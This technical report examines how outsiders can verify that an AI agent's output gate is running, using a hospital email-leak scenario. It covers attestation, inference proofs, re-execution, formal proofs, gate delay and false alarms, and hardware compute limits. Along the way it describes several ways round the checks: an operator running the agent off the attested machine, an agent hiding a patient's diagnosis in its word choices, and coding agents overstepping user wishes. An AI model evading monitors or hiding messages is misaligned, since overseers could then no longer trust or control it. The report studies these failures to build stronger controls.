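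The measurement also has to include the policy. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the measured program is a general loader that can run many models, so its hash stays the same whichever model it loads. Similarly, if a gate reads its policy from a file after starting, its hash stays the same whichever policy it reads. The hospital could load a policy that permits everything, and the quote would still match. The gate can fix this by hashing the policy file and adding that hash to the quote.

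A matching quote can be worthless if the TEE is in debug mode or the program is an old version with known flaws. Debug mode lets the operator inspect and alter the running program, so the auditor must reject quotes from that mode. The auditor must also remove flawed old versions from the list of expected values, for the same reason that firmware needs rollback protection.

### From loading to coverage

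An attestation quote describes one TEE at one moment. It doesn't cover other programs on the server or other machines. The operator could run an unmodified gate on one machine to produce quotes for the auditor while running the agent on another.

A signing key can close part of this gap. The gate creates the key inside the TEE and includes the public half in its attestation quote. A valid signature on a permit then shows that the attested code issued it. If the mail server rejects every message without such a permit, the auditor can conclude that all email sent through that server passed the gate.

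The same method can allow only servers running the gate to decrypt the model's weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the TEE sends a separate key server a quote containing a one-time public key. The key server checks the quote, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that TEE can decrypt it. If the attested program includes the gate and has no output path that bypasses it, and nobody has an unencrypted copy of the weights, every output from this model must pass through the gate.

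An administrator who controls the cloud account could undo this arrangement by editing one of the key server's rules to release the weights to a program with no gate. The regulator would therefore have to run the key server or control changes to its rules. If the regulator ran the server, the hospital's agent would stop working whenever the server did.

An easier test of coverage is to compare the number of messages sent with the number of permits issued. If the mail server sent 1,204 messages from the agent's account yesterday and the gate issued 1,203 permits, one message bypassed the gate. This only works if the hospital's managers can't edit both sets of records, so at least one should be kept in an append-only log. The comparison also misses anything the agent sent without using the mail server.

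### Extending attestation to the accelerator

The email gate runs on the server's main processor, so a quote from that processor is enough to identify the gate. The auditor also needs evidence from the GPU if the regulator has approved only one model, or if part of the gate, such as a probe of the model's activations, runs there.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. In one, the accelerator has its own TEE and signs its own quotes, as NVIDIA's H100 can. The encrypted data may then go straight to the accelerator, with programs on the main processor only passing it along. This is good for privacy, but a gate on the main processor would be unable to read the data. In the other approach, each chip has a TEE, and an encrypted connection links the two. The gate can then read the model's reply inside the main processor's TEE, and the auditor has two quotes to check.

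The other approach is for older accelerators without a TEE. The processor's TEE takes sole control of the accelerator, so no other program can send it work. The paper warns that this is "not airtight", because data crosses between the chips unencrypted. It also leaves out the links between accelerators, although a large model may run on many of them at once. An auditor of such a system would need separate evidence about those links.

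### Proving the computation itself

Attestation asks the auditor to trust a chipmaker. A cryptographic proof of the computation replaces that trust with mathematics. For a language model, the statement to prove is:

y = F(W, x, r)

The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of model weights. It then attaches to each reply a proof that the model's program produced that reply from those weights, the prompt, and the seed for any random choices. If the proof also hides the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

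Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's arithmetic, gives a simple illustration. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C, where each is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Recomputing C by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random column of numbers v and test whether

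A(Bv) = Cv

which takes about 50 million. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Real proof systems use more elaborate random tests that cover a whole model, and the server has to commit to its numbers before it learns which test it faces.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a single-GPU prover for open models. FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), also hides the weights. The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic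 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the other details in the table come from Solberg.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
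| Overhead compared with ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times, across the models tested | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, one token |

The Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so a regulator could afford proofs for a sample of replies or for a few high-risk actions. Both systems also lose some accuracy, because a proof requires an exactly defined computation and they therefore replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers. On one standard text collection, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The hospital would have to use the whole-number version for its real work, since the proof applies only to that version.

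*Towards Verifiable AI* also tests a much lighter method. The server commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The auditor checks them in about 12 milliseconds. A single check covers only a small part of the computation, so it is weaker evidence than a proof of the whole.

The program whose execution must be proved can be much smaller for a gate than for a language model. Comparing an email's recipients with a list of domains takes so few steps that proving it was done would take little computation. If the gate uses a classifier, the computation needed for the proof grows with the size of the classifier.

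In either case, the proof shows that an agreed program returned "pass" for a particular input. Suppose the hospital's classifier recognises patient records in spreadsheets but misses them in ordinary prose. If the clerk pastes four hundred diagnoses into the body of an email, the classifier returns "pass" and the hospital gets a valid proof of that mistaken result. Like a permit, the proof also has to contain the fingerprint of the email that was actually sent.

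### Re-running a sample

The auditor can also take logged requests and run them again on a trusted machine. If someone tampered with a share p of the outputs and the auditor re-runs k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the gate's decisions were tampered with and an outsider re-runs 300 chosen at random, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered decision. If only one email in 10,000 was a leak, a sample of 300 emails has a 3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a gate that an administrator has switched off for weeks, but unlikely to find a single leaked spreadsheet.

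An outsider also needs a log to verify that the gate ran. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out models, doesn't record requests unless the customer turns logging on, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze.

Re-running a simple gate is easy because the same email and policy always give the same decision. Re-running a model is harder because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and its workload. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the work differently. A tiny difference can change one word, and every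 later word depends on it. A dishonest provider can therefore blame any mismatch on rounding.

*EigenAI* (2026) controls the sources of variation so that every honest re-run gives identical bits, and any dispute can be settled by comparing outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead imitates the provider's system without changing it. Its software runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding decision of four NVIDIA chips, including the A100 and H100. The provider has to report its hardware, software versions and the number of requests it processed together. The auditor uses this report to predict the exact output, and the provider passes only if its output matches. The check also tends to expose a false hardware report, because a different chip would have rounded differently.

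*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences within a limit. A model normally picks each word partly at random, using a seed. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, an honest re-run should pick nearly the same words, so a pattern of disagreements points to a different model or altered settings. The provider does no extra computation because the words are the evidence.

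However, a comparison that tolerates differences is less secure. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* cites work on how a tampered system could hide a message in variations that no auditor can check. Unless the comparison is exact, an agent in the hospital could in principle encode a patient's diagnosis in its choice between equally good words.

All these methods require the auditor, or at least a trusted machine, to have the model. For the hospital's gate, the regulator would also need the original emails, including any patient records in them. The regulator could run the checks on the hospital's premises, or in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that releases only the results.

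### Proving the gate's own code

Re-running 300 emails can't show how the gate would treat the next one. A formal proof can, because it covers every possible input. The engineer writes the rule as a mathematical statement:

for every email m with an attachment, if gate(m) = allow, then every recipient of m has an address on the hospital's list

A proof assistant such as Lean then checks each step of an argument that the code satisfies the statement. The engineer should also prove that the gate allows every email whose recipients are all on the list, because a gate that blocks everything would satisfy the first statement.

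A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. If the engineer defines "recipient" as an address on the "To" line, a gate that ignores "Bcc" will pass with a valid proof, even though the spreadsheet still reaches the consultant as a hidden recipient.

There can also be a gap between the proved design and the running program. FlashProve's protocol is proved in Lean, but, as Solberg points out, Anthropic's engineers have only tested the C++ and GPU code that implements it. The gap is smaller for the monitor in *Tether* because its verified policy compiles directly into the program. Attestation can then connect the proof to the hospital's server. The auditor builds the program from the proved source, computes its hash and looks for that hash in the quote.

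### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes secure hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets a stated rule. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which programs come with such proofs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, so a small, simple checker could control programs written by an AI far more capable than its owners. Nobody would have to trust the AI, even if it wrote both the program and the proof.

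A proof shows something about what a program does. Secure boot checks only who signed the program, and the signer may have approved it through carelessness or corruption.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people fear most are physical. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful, someone would need an accurate model of how each sequence affects the human body. No such model exists, and even a good one would need detailed measurements of the people and surroundings involved. Dickson also argues that a guarantee about a physical machine can't just be passed along with it, because someone has to inspect the machine to confirm that it still matches the description in the proof.

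The first of these objections hardly affects the email rule, since addresses and attachment fields are already symbols. It is decisive against a chip claimed to run only harmless code, because "harmless" depends on the world outside the chip. Both need inspection, because a proof about the gate's design can't show whether somebody has added a second network card to the server.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help enough in time. That now looks too pessimistic about the proofs themselves, which used to take a great deal of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, had taken about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In 2026, AI systems produced a series of new mathematical results with machine-checked proofs. A gate with a few hundred lines of code is a modest target by comparison, and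 a buyer can now reasonably ask a vendor for a proof, which would have been unrealistic five years ago.

Even when a proof is easy to produce, someone still has to check that the theorem states the right thing. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses attacks that Anthropic's AI found on encryption schemes. When an attack recovers a key within hours, anyone can run the code and see that it works. For subtler results, Lean proofs help, but they are "highly sensitive" to the theorem's wording, and checking that wording often takes a human expert. Similarly, if an AI writes a ten-thousand-line proof about a gate, the auditor can let a computer check the proof and spend the time on the ten lines that define "recipient", "attachment" and "allow".

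### What the evidence rests on

Every quote depends on the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who steals or misuses the key at the top of the chain can produce valid quotes claiming that a chip that doesn't exist is running any code they choose. Someone who steals a single chip's key can imitate only that chip in software, until the manufacturer revokes its certificate. A regulator may also hesitate to rely on a chipmaker that answers to another country's government.

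Physical access is a particular problem because the people the regulator suspects own the building, and NVIDIA's confidential mode isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have published several attacks that break the isolation of commercial TEEs or extract their signing keys, some with inexpensive equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats resistance to tampering, especially by governments, as an open research problem. A simpler answer for the hospital is to put the server in a data centre that hospital managers can't enter.

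NVIDIA also excludes denial of service, according to a white paper that noze quotes. An operator can always unplug the server or block the auditor's request, so the regulator has to treat a missing attestation quote as a failed check.

The signatures themselves may also weaken. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

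Most software can be updated to make such a move, but a signature check in a chip's read-only memory can't be, and the rest of secure boot depends on that check. If an attacker could forge signatures for it, the chip would start firmware without the gate. If the attacker could also forge the chip's quotes, the auditor would see nothing wrong. Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some devices may need replacing (NSA, 2026).

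Two of the newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are also open to question. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind them. Anthropic found no practical way to break either but is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The two companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced together. Firmware makers can instead use signatures built only from hash functions, which the NSA already recommends for firmware and which don't use the mathematics behind ML-DSA.

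If someone learns to forge a chip's signatures in 2028, they can also create a quote dated 2026 that shows an approved gate on a server that never had one. The auditor should therefore store each quote in an append-only log on the day it arrives, so that a later forgery has no matching entry.

Only a small group knows which chips the December findings affect. Before buying a gate that relies on hardware, the hospital should ask the vendor which algorithm checks the first piece of firmware, which one signs the quotes, and whether either can change without a new chip.

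## What the gate costs in delay, false alarms and downtime

Even a gate that outsiders can verify makes staff wait while it checks an email, stops some harmless emails, and lets nothing out when it breaks down. Few of the patents and proposals give figures for these problems. One exception is Aegis, for which Mazzocchetti, the founder of SPQR Technologies, published measurements in March 2026.

### Aegis and its measurements

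When an agent starts under Aegis, a step called the Genesis Lock ties together the hardware's identity, the signed policy and the public key of the authority that set up the system. If they fail to verify, nothing runs. Once the agent is running, a verification agent checks each output, and the publishing gate releases it only with a "proof of conduct", a cryptographic proof that the output complied with the policy. The proof also goes into a hash-chained log. Aegis also intercepts operating system calls, so another company's agent can't write to a file or the network without passing the gate.

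If the verification agent confirms a breach, the system seals its log, signs a shutdown certificate and halts. "No administrator can intervene," Mazzocchetti writes, although a quorum of validators can reinstate the system afterwards.

Mazzocchetti tested the design by giving matched tasks to two agents, one under Aegis and one without a gate. The tasks mixed permitted and forbidden actions. Each trial covered 10,000 decisions, and the results come from five runs. A separate test, repeated 100 times, altered the policy's hash while the system was running.

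| Measure | With Aegis | Without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which published behaviour stayed within the policy | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| Episodes in which the gate blocked an output | 12.3% | 0% |
| Episodes needed to recover after a disturbance | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Median delay added to publishing | 9.4 ms | None |
| Median time to verify a proof after tampering | 238 ms | Not tested |

The comparison was easy to win because the second agent had no filter. A short list of forbidden actions might also have raised its score considerably. Mazzocchetti leaves the comparison with ordinary guardrails to future work, so the result doesn't show what the cryptography adds. The score also measures compliance only with the gate's own policy. If a hospital's policy mistakenly allowed patient records to go to private accounts, the clerk's spreadsheet would count as compliant.

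The blocked outputs cannot explain most of the improvement. Violations occurred in 34.3% of episodes without the gate and 1.8% with it, a difference of 32.5 percentage points, but the gate blocked something in only 12.3% of episodes. Even if every block prevented a violation, about 20 points must have come from something else. The agent without a gate was "stateless", meaning that it kept no memory between steps, so the governed agent may simply have been the better agent. Aegis may also have deferred some outputs without counting them as blocked.

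The remaining 1.8% of actions that violated the policy got past the gate, although Mazzocchetti describes such actions as "operationally non executable". The paper doesn't explain how this happened.

The tamper test covered only a changed hash, which any program that compares two hashes will detect. The attacker in Mazzocchetti's threat model can reach the machine's memory and files, so they could try to replace the verification agent or open a second route out, but the test included neither attack. Hardware-rooted attestation is left for future work, so the results don't show that an outsider could confirm which code was running.

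The source code is closed, and Mazzocchetti owns the technology. According to the paper, all the testing was internal, and independent replication would strengthen the claims. Until someone else replicates the tests, a buyer should treat the figures as the developer's own estimates.

### Delay

Aegis added a 9.4 ms delay to publishing, which by the paper's definition includes generating and verifying a proof, yet verification alone took 238 ms in the tamper test. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A routine proof may be much smaller than the one that follows tampering. Alternatively, Aegis may verify routine proofs in the background after releasing the output, which would make it a monitor rather than a gate for those outputs.

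It also claims verification in "under 250 ms" but reports a median of 238 ms, plus or minus 17. If the 17 is a standard deviation and the times follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the trials took longer than 250 ms, so a builder would need to allow for longer delays.

Whether 238 ms matters depends on how often the gate has to check. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 ms per token, or 6 seconds for a 300-token email.

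one check on the finished email: 6 + 0.238 ≈ 6.2 seconds

one check on every token: 6 + (300 × 0.238) ≈ 77 seconds

Users would not notice the first delay but would not tolerate the second. A check this long is practical for each action but not for each token. Even 9.4 ms per token would add 2.8 seconds to the email, almost half the time it takes to write.

Sharma puts filtering at about 0.033 ms per token and remote attestation at more than 200 ms, so the gate filters every token but renews its attestation only once a minute.

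Small delays also add up when an agent makes many tool calls. A single session may involve dozens or hundreds of them, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). At 238 ms each, 200 calls would add about 48 seconds. The paper puts a lookup in a fixed rule table at microseconds, and reasoning about a task's scope or a value's origin at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

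Measurements of software gates show a similar gap. *AgentWall* (2026) tests a gate that compares tool calls with fixed rules on the user's own computer, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) tests a service that checks an agent's authority before each call. The local version was more than three times slower than the cloud version because it had to start a separate Python process, though the cloud figure leaves out the customer's network delay. Fixing a detail like that could save a builder more time than buying a special chip.

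Gates that use a language model are far slower. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), on browser agents, describes a fast local filter in front of a cloud model. The paper reports that the filter is about 17,000 times faster than the model, but its averages give a ratio of 4,800. The filter removed only 13.1% of inputs, so most still had to wait for the cloud. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives a reason for each decision and asks a question when it needs clarification. It adds about 42% to the agent's time per step. A simpler classifier, LlamaGuard, took a tenth as long but returned only "safe" or "unsafe".

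In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), each command first runs in a sandbox, and the reviewing model then gets a short report of what changed. In one case, a user asked for a routine database command that would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The median approval took about as long with the report as without it, so most of the wait comes from the model.

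| Source | What the gate does | Stated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichwein | Compares a movement with a boundary | Under 0.0001 ms; about 0.007 ms for the full cycle | Asserted |
| BRIK64 | Evaluates a policy in fixed circuits | Under 0.01 ms | Asserted |
| Sharma | Filters each token | Under 1 ms | Asserted, as a target |
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Classifies and enforces at a gateway | Under 100 ms | Asserted, as a target |
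| *AgentWall* | Applies fixed rules to tool calls | 0.2 ms on average | Measured on about ten tests |
| *The Cognitive Firewall* | Filters locally, then asks a cloud model | 0.06 ms, then 288 ms on average | Measured |
| Mazzocchetti | Proves compliance with a sealed policy | 9.4 ms to publish; 238 ms to verify after tampering | Measured by the owner |
| *Before the Tool Call* | Checks an agent's authority | 53 ms in the cloud, 174 ms locally (medians) | Measured on 1,000 requests per mode |
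| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Reviews each step with a model | 1.57 seconds | Measured on 277 steps |
| *Shall We Approve?* | Tries the command, then reviews it with a model | 3.2 seconds (median) | Measured |

The smallest delay figures are for the special chips, and nobody has published a measurement for any of them. These figures also leave out the slow part of the work. BRIK64's ten microseconds start after a translator has turned the email into a few numbers. If the translator needed a language model that took 1.5 seconds to find the patient records, the hospital would wait 1.5 seconds no matter how fast the chip was.

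Skipping the check for minor actions, reusing old decisions and checking actions in batches all save time, but *Authorization Architectures* warns that each leaves an opening for an attacker. It suggests a fast path for actions already known to be safe and a slow path for everything else. The hospital could pass internal emails after a simple address check and use the language model to check only messages to outsiders. An attacker would then try to make the email carrying the spreadsheet look internal, so the rule that sorts the emails needs as much care as the slow check.

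### False alarms

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so a gate with even a low error rate can wrongly stop many actions. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its gate catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others.

harmful actions stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless actions stopped: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one in 54 of the gate's stops is correct, and five harmful actions still get through. The builder would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 to have as few false alarms as correct stops.

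The burden depends on what happens after a stop. If the gate gives the agent a reason and lets it try something else, the organisation has to run about 5,000 retries a day. If a person spends a minute on each stop, the reviews take 85 hours a day, which requires eleven people on eight-hour shifts. If each stop shuts the system down, it shuts down every 17 seconds on average.

Aegis is unclear about whether every blocked output shuts the system down. Its published algorithm locks the system down after any failed check. Since the gate blocked outputs in 12.3% of episodes, this would mean a shutdown about every eight episodes, which is hard to reconcile with trials of 10,000 decisions. Elsewhere the paper says the gate may defer or veto an output, and it reserves lockdown for integrity failures. A buyer would need to ask which version the product follows.

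Anthropic has published error rates for a gate in daily use, the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code. Like the company's weapons classifiers, it has a quick first stage and a slower second one. The first stage, tuned to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, and the second cut the false alarms to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be between about 9% and 30%.

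A rate of 0.4% still adds up over a long task. If the gate checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

If every failed check shut the agent down, more than half of such tasks would end early even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends.

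OpenAI built something similar for its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, so only 720 needed review. The reviewing model refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The sample doesn't show how many of the seven refusals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions.

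A gate's settings can affect its false-alarm rate as much as the choice of classifier. The gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 at maximum security. Most of these false alarms came from a classifier trained to spot malicious text, which labelled ordinary actions, such as sending an email, as attacks, with complete confidence. The default result is also uncertain, because a gate with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would pass all 50 legitimate actions about one time in thirteen.

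People respond to false alarms by bypassing the gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI's team found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

Having a person make every decision doesn't solve the problem either. In the same article, Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they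 had less to lose. Even so, the decline supports the concern about asking the records officer too often.

### Downtime

A fail-closed gate blocks work whenever anything it depends on fails. The hospital's gate might need five services: a log, a policy store, a consent register, a signing service and an attestation service. Suppose each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others.

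all five working: 0.999^5 ≈ 99.5%

time blocked: 0.5% of 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours a year

Each service alone would be down for less than nine hours a year. If each had a second copy that failed independently of the first, both copies of a service would in theory be down together for about 32 seconds a year, and the gate would be down for less than three minutes.

But copies often fail together, just as identical validators make the same mistakes. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's account of such a failure. Google uses a program called Service Control, which runs separately in every region, to check each request to its cloud services for authorisation, policy and quotas. On June 12, 2025, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's system copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blanks.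 The faulty code had been in place for two weeks, but no earlier policy had triggered it.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they read from. To guard against a similar failure, a hospital can install each new policy on one server first and test it for missing fields before copying it to the rest.

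Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests would continue if a check broke. That is sensible for a quota, where the worst result is usually that a customer uses too much. If the gate enforcing the hospital's email rule failed open, anyone who could crash it could send out the spreadsheet.

Faulty protective software has already disrupted hospitals. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to find disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing medical images. Most hospital services recovered within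 six hours, but some were down for more than two days. The internet scans couldn't show whether patients were harmed or whether staff had worked around the failure.

A gate in a driver or a hypervisor would sit as deep in the machine as CrowdStrike's software, and a bad update could do similar damage. CrowdStrike's software is not an AI gate, though, and it crashed the computers without deciding to block anything.

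### When blocking is the dangerous choice

Failing closed is right for the clerk's email, because the consultant can wait a day for the cardiology figures. The same rule could hurt a heart patient being taken by ambulance to another hospital if the doctors there needed the patient's records at once.

US health-privacy law requires an emergency access procedure for systems that hold patient records (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). The medical insurer LAMMICO explains that this procedure must let staff obtain the records they need in an emergency. A gate on the patient database that no administrator could override would be hard to reconcile with that rule. A hospital could keep the gate for its AI agent and give named doctors a separate way in that records every use and alerts the records office.

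Infusion pumps raise a harder problem, because a gate that cuts off the flow when its log server fails could kill a patient who needs the drug to keep up their blood pressure. The gate should instead block the agent's change, keep the pump at the last approved rate and sound an alarm.

Many infusion pumps already contain a simple gate. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* explains that the pump compares the programmed dose with limits the hospital has set. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning. At a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a new dose or bypass the limit by no longer using the safety software.

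Records from newborn care show why both kinds are useful. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff tried to exceed a maximum hard limit 160 times between 2014 and 2016, once with 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these stops and judged 15 to be real discrepancies, while the other five apparently came from nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Across all types of limit, staff overrode 11,575 of 15,720 alerts. If all those alerts had been hard stops, nurses would have had to reprogram the pump or abandon its safety software thousands more times.

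The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance, for each kind of action, what should happen when the gate can't reach a decision.

| The agent's action | If the gate can't decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email to an outside address | Block it and hold it for a person | It can usually wait, and nobody can recall it |
| Records for a patient in an ambulance | Block the agent and let a named doctor send them | Delay could harm the patient |
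| Warning to a ward about a test result | Deliver it inside the hospital and log it | A false warning usually costs less than a missing one |
| Change to an infusion rate | Keep the last approved rate and sound an alarm | Stopping the drug and changing it unchecked are both risky |

Attackers can exploit either choice. In Sharma's design, every agent halts if it can't renew its attestation, so someone who jams the network for longer than a minute can stop all of them. Sharma accepts this risk so that agents never act on an outdated policy, and recommends backup routes to the attestation service. If the hospital lets an action through during a failure, an attacker has a reason to cause a failure. The ward warning is a tolerable exception only if it has a fixed format and can't leave the building, since an agent could otherwise put four hundred diagnoses in it.

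## Rules a chip can enforce without judging content

A gate that reads emails is slow and sometimes wrong mainly because it has to interpret them. Researchers in hardware governance, who study how to regulate AI through the chips it runs on, avoid this by proposing rules about things a chip can check itself, such as how many operations it has done, whether it has a current licence, where it is and how fast it runs. These rules are exact, so nobody has to define harm. But none of them would identify the hospital's email as wrong, because a counter or a licence check gives the same result for four hundred patients' records as for a harmless table of monthly totals.

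| Mechanism | What it checks or controls | What exists | A harm it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The total computation behind a model | A design, and a prototype that measures power | Misuse of a model trained within the limit |
| Embedded off-switches | Whether the chip has a current licence | A design paper | Anything a licensed chip does |
| Enclave that needs the owner's permission | Whether the model's owner allows an inference | A working demonstration | Misuse of another copy of the model |
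| Dynamic throttling | How fast the chip runs a language model | A simulation | Any harm that takes little computing |
| Location check | Whether the chip is in an approved place | A bill in Congress | Misuse in an approved place |

### Counting operations across a cluster

Two countries might agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Regulators in Europe and the United States already use such counts as a rough measure of a model's capability. Each country would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would build the inspection into the hardware, which would check the work and release only a signed statement that the developer had kept to the rule.

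One of the design's two main parts is the guarantee processor, a small computer that sits next to the accelerator and runs the checks. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be open, so that each side can compare the plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other two can outvote it.

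The secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough for checking past use. It isn't enough to enforce a rule on future use, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break in. A tamper-responsive enclosure would destroy the accelerator before the owner could reach it. For example, drilling through a fine conductive mesh in the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance, and that change could release a charge that burns out the chip. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though at an unknown cost per device.

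A guarantee processor on the side of the board would depend on other components for information, which an attacker could falsify. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design therefore includes an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The processor can then monitor or stop any of them, even if the accelerator itself is not trusted.

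The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator's core, the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory but only 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock on the network card, which other companies can replace without redesigning the accelerator. But accelerators in the same rack often exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. The enclosure would then have to surround the whole group, and the interlock would have to count the group as one unit.

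Adding up the operations is difficult because accelerators constantly pass results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000.

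In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock instead keeps a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. It sends this log ahead of any data. The receiving interlock compares the two logs and keeps the higher figure for each accelerator *s*:

new log[s] = max(own log[s], received log[s])

The example then comes out correctly:

A after its own work: A = 2,000

B after receiving A's data and doing its own work: A = 2,000, B = 1,000

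A after receiving B's data: A = 2,000, B = 1,000, total 3,000

An accelerator might keep working while it sends a message, so later operations could affect the end of the message without appearing in the log at the start. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for these operations to its count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. The logs stay small, at about 30 megabytes per accelerator in a cluster of a million, whereas a full record of every operation in a cluster of 100,000 would grow by about a gigabyte a second.

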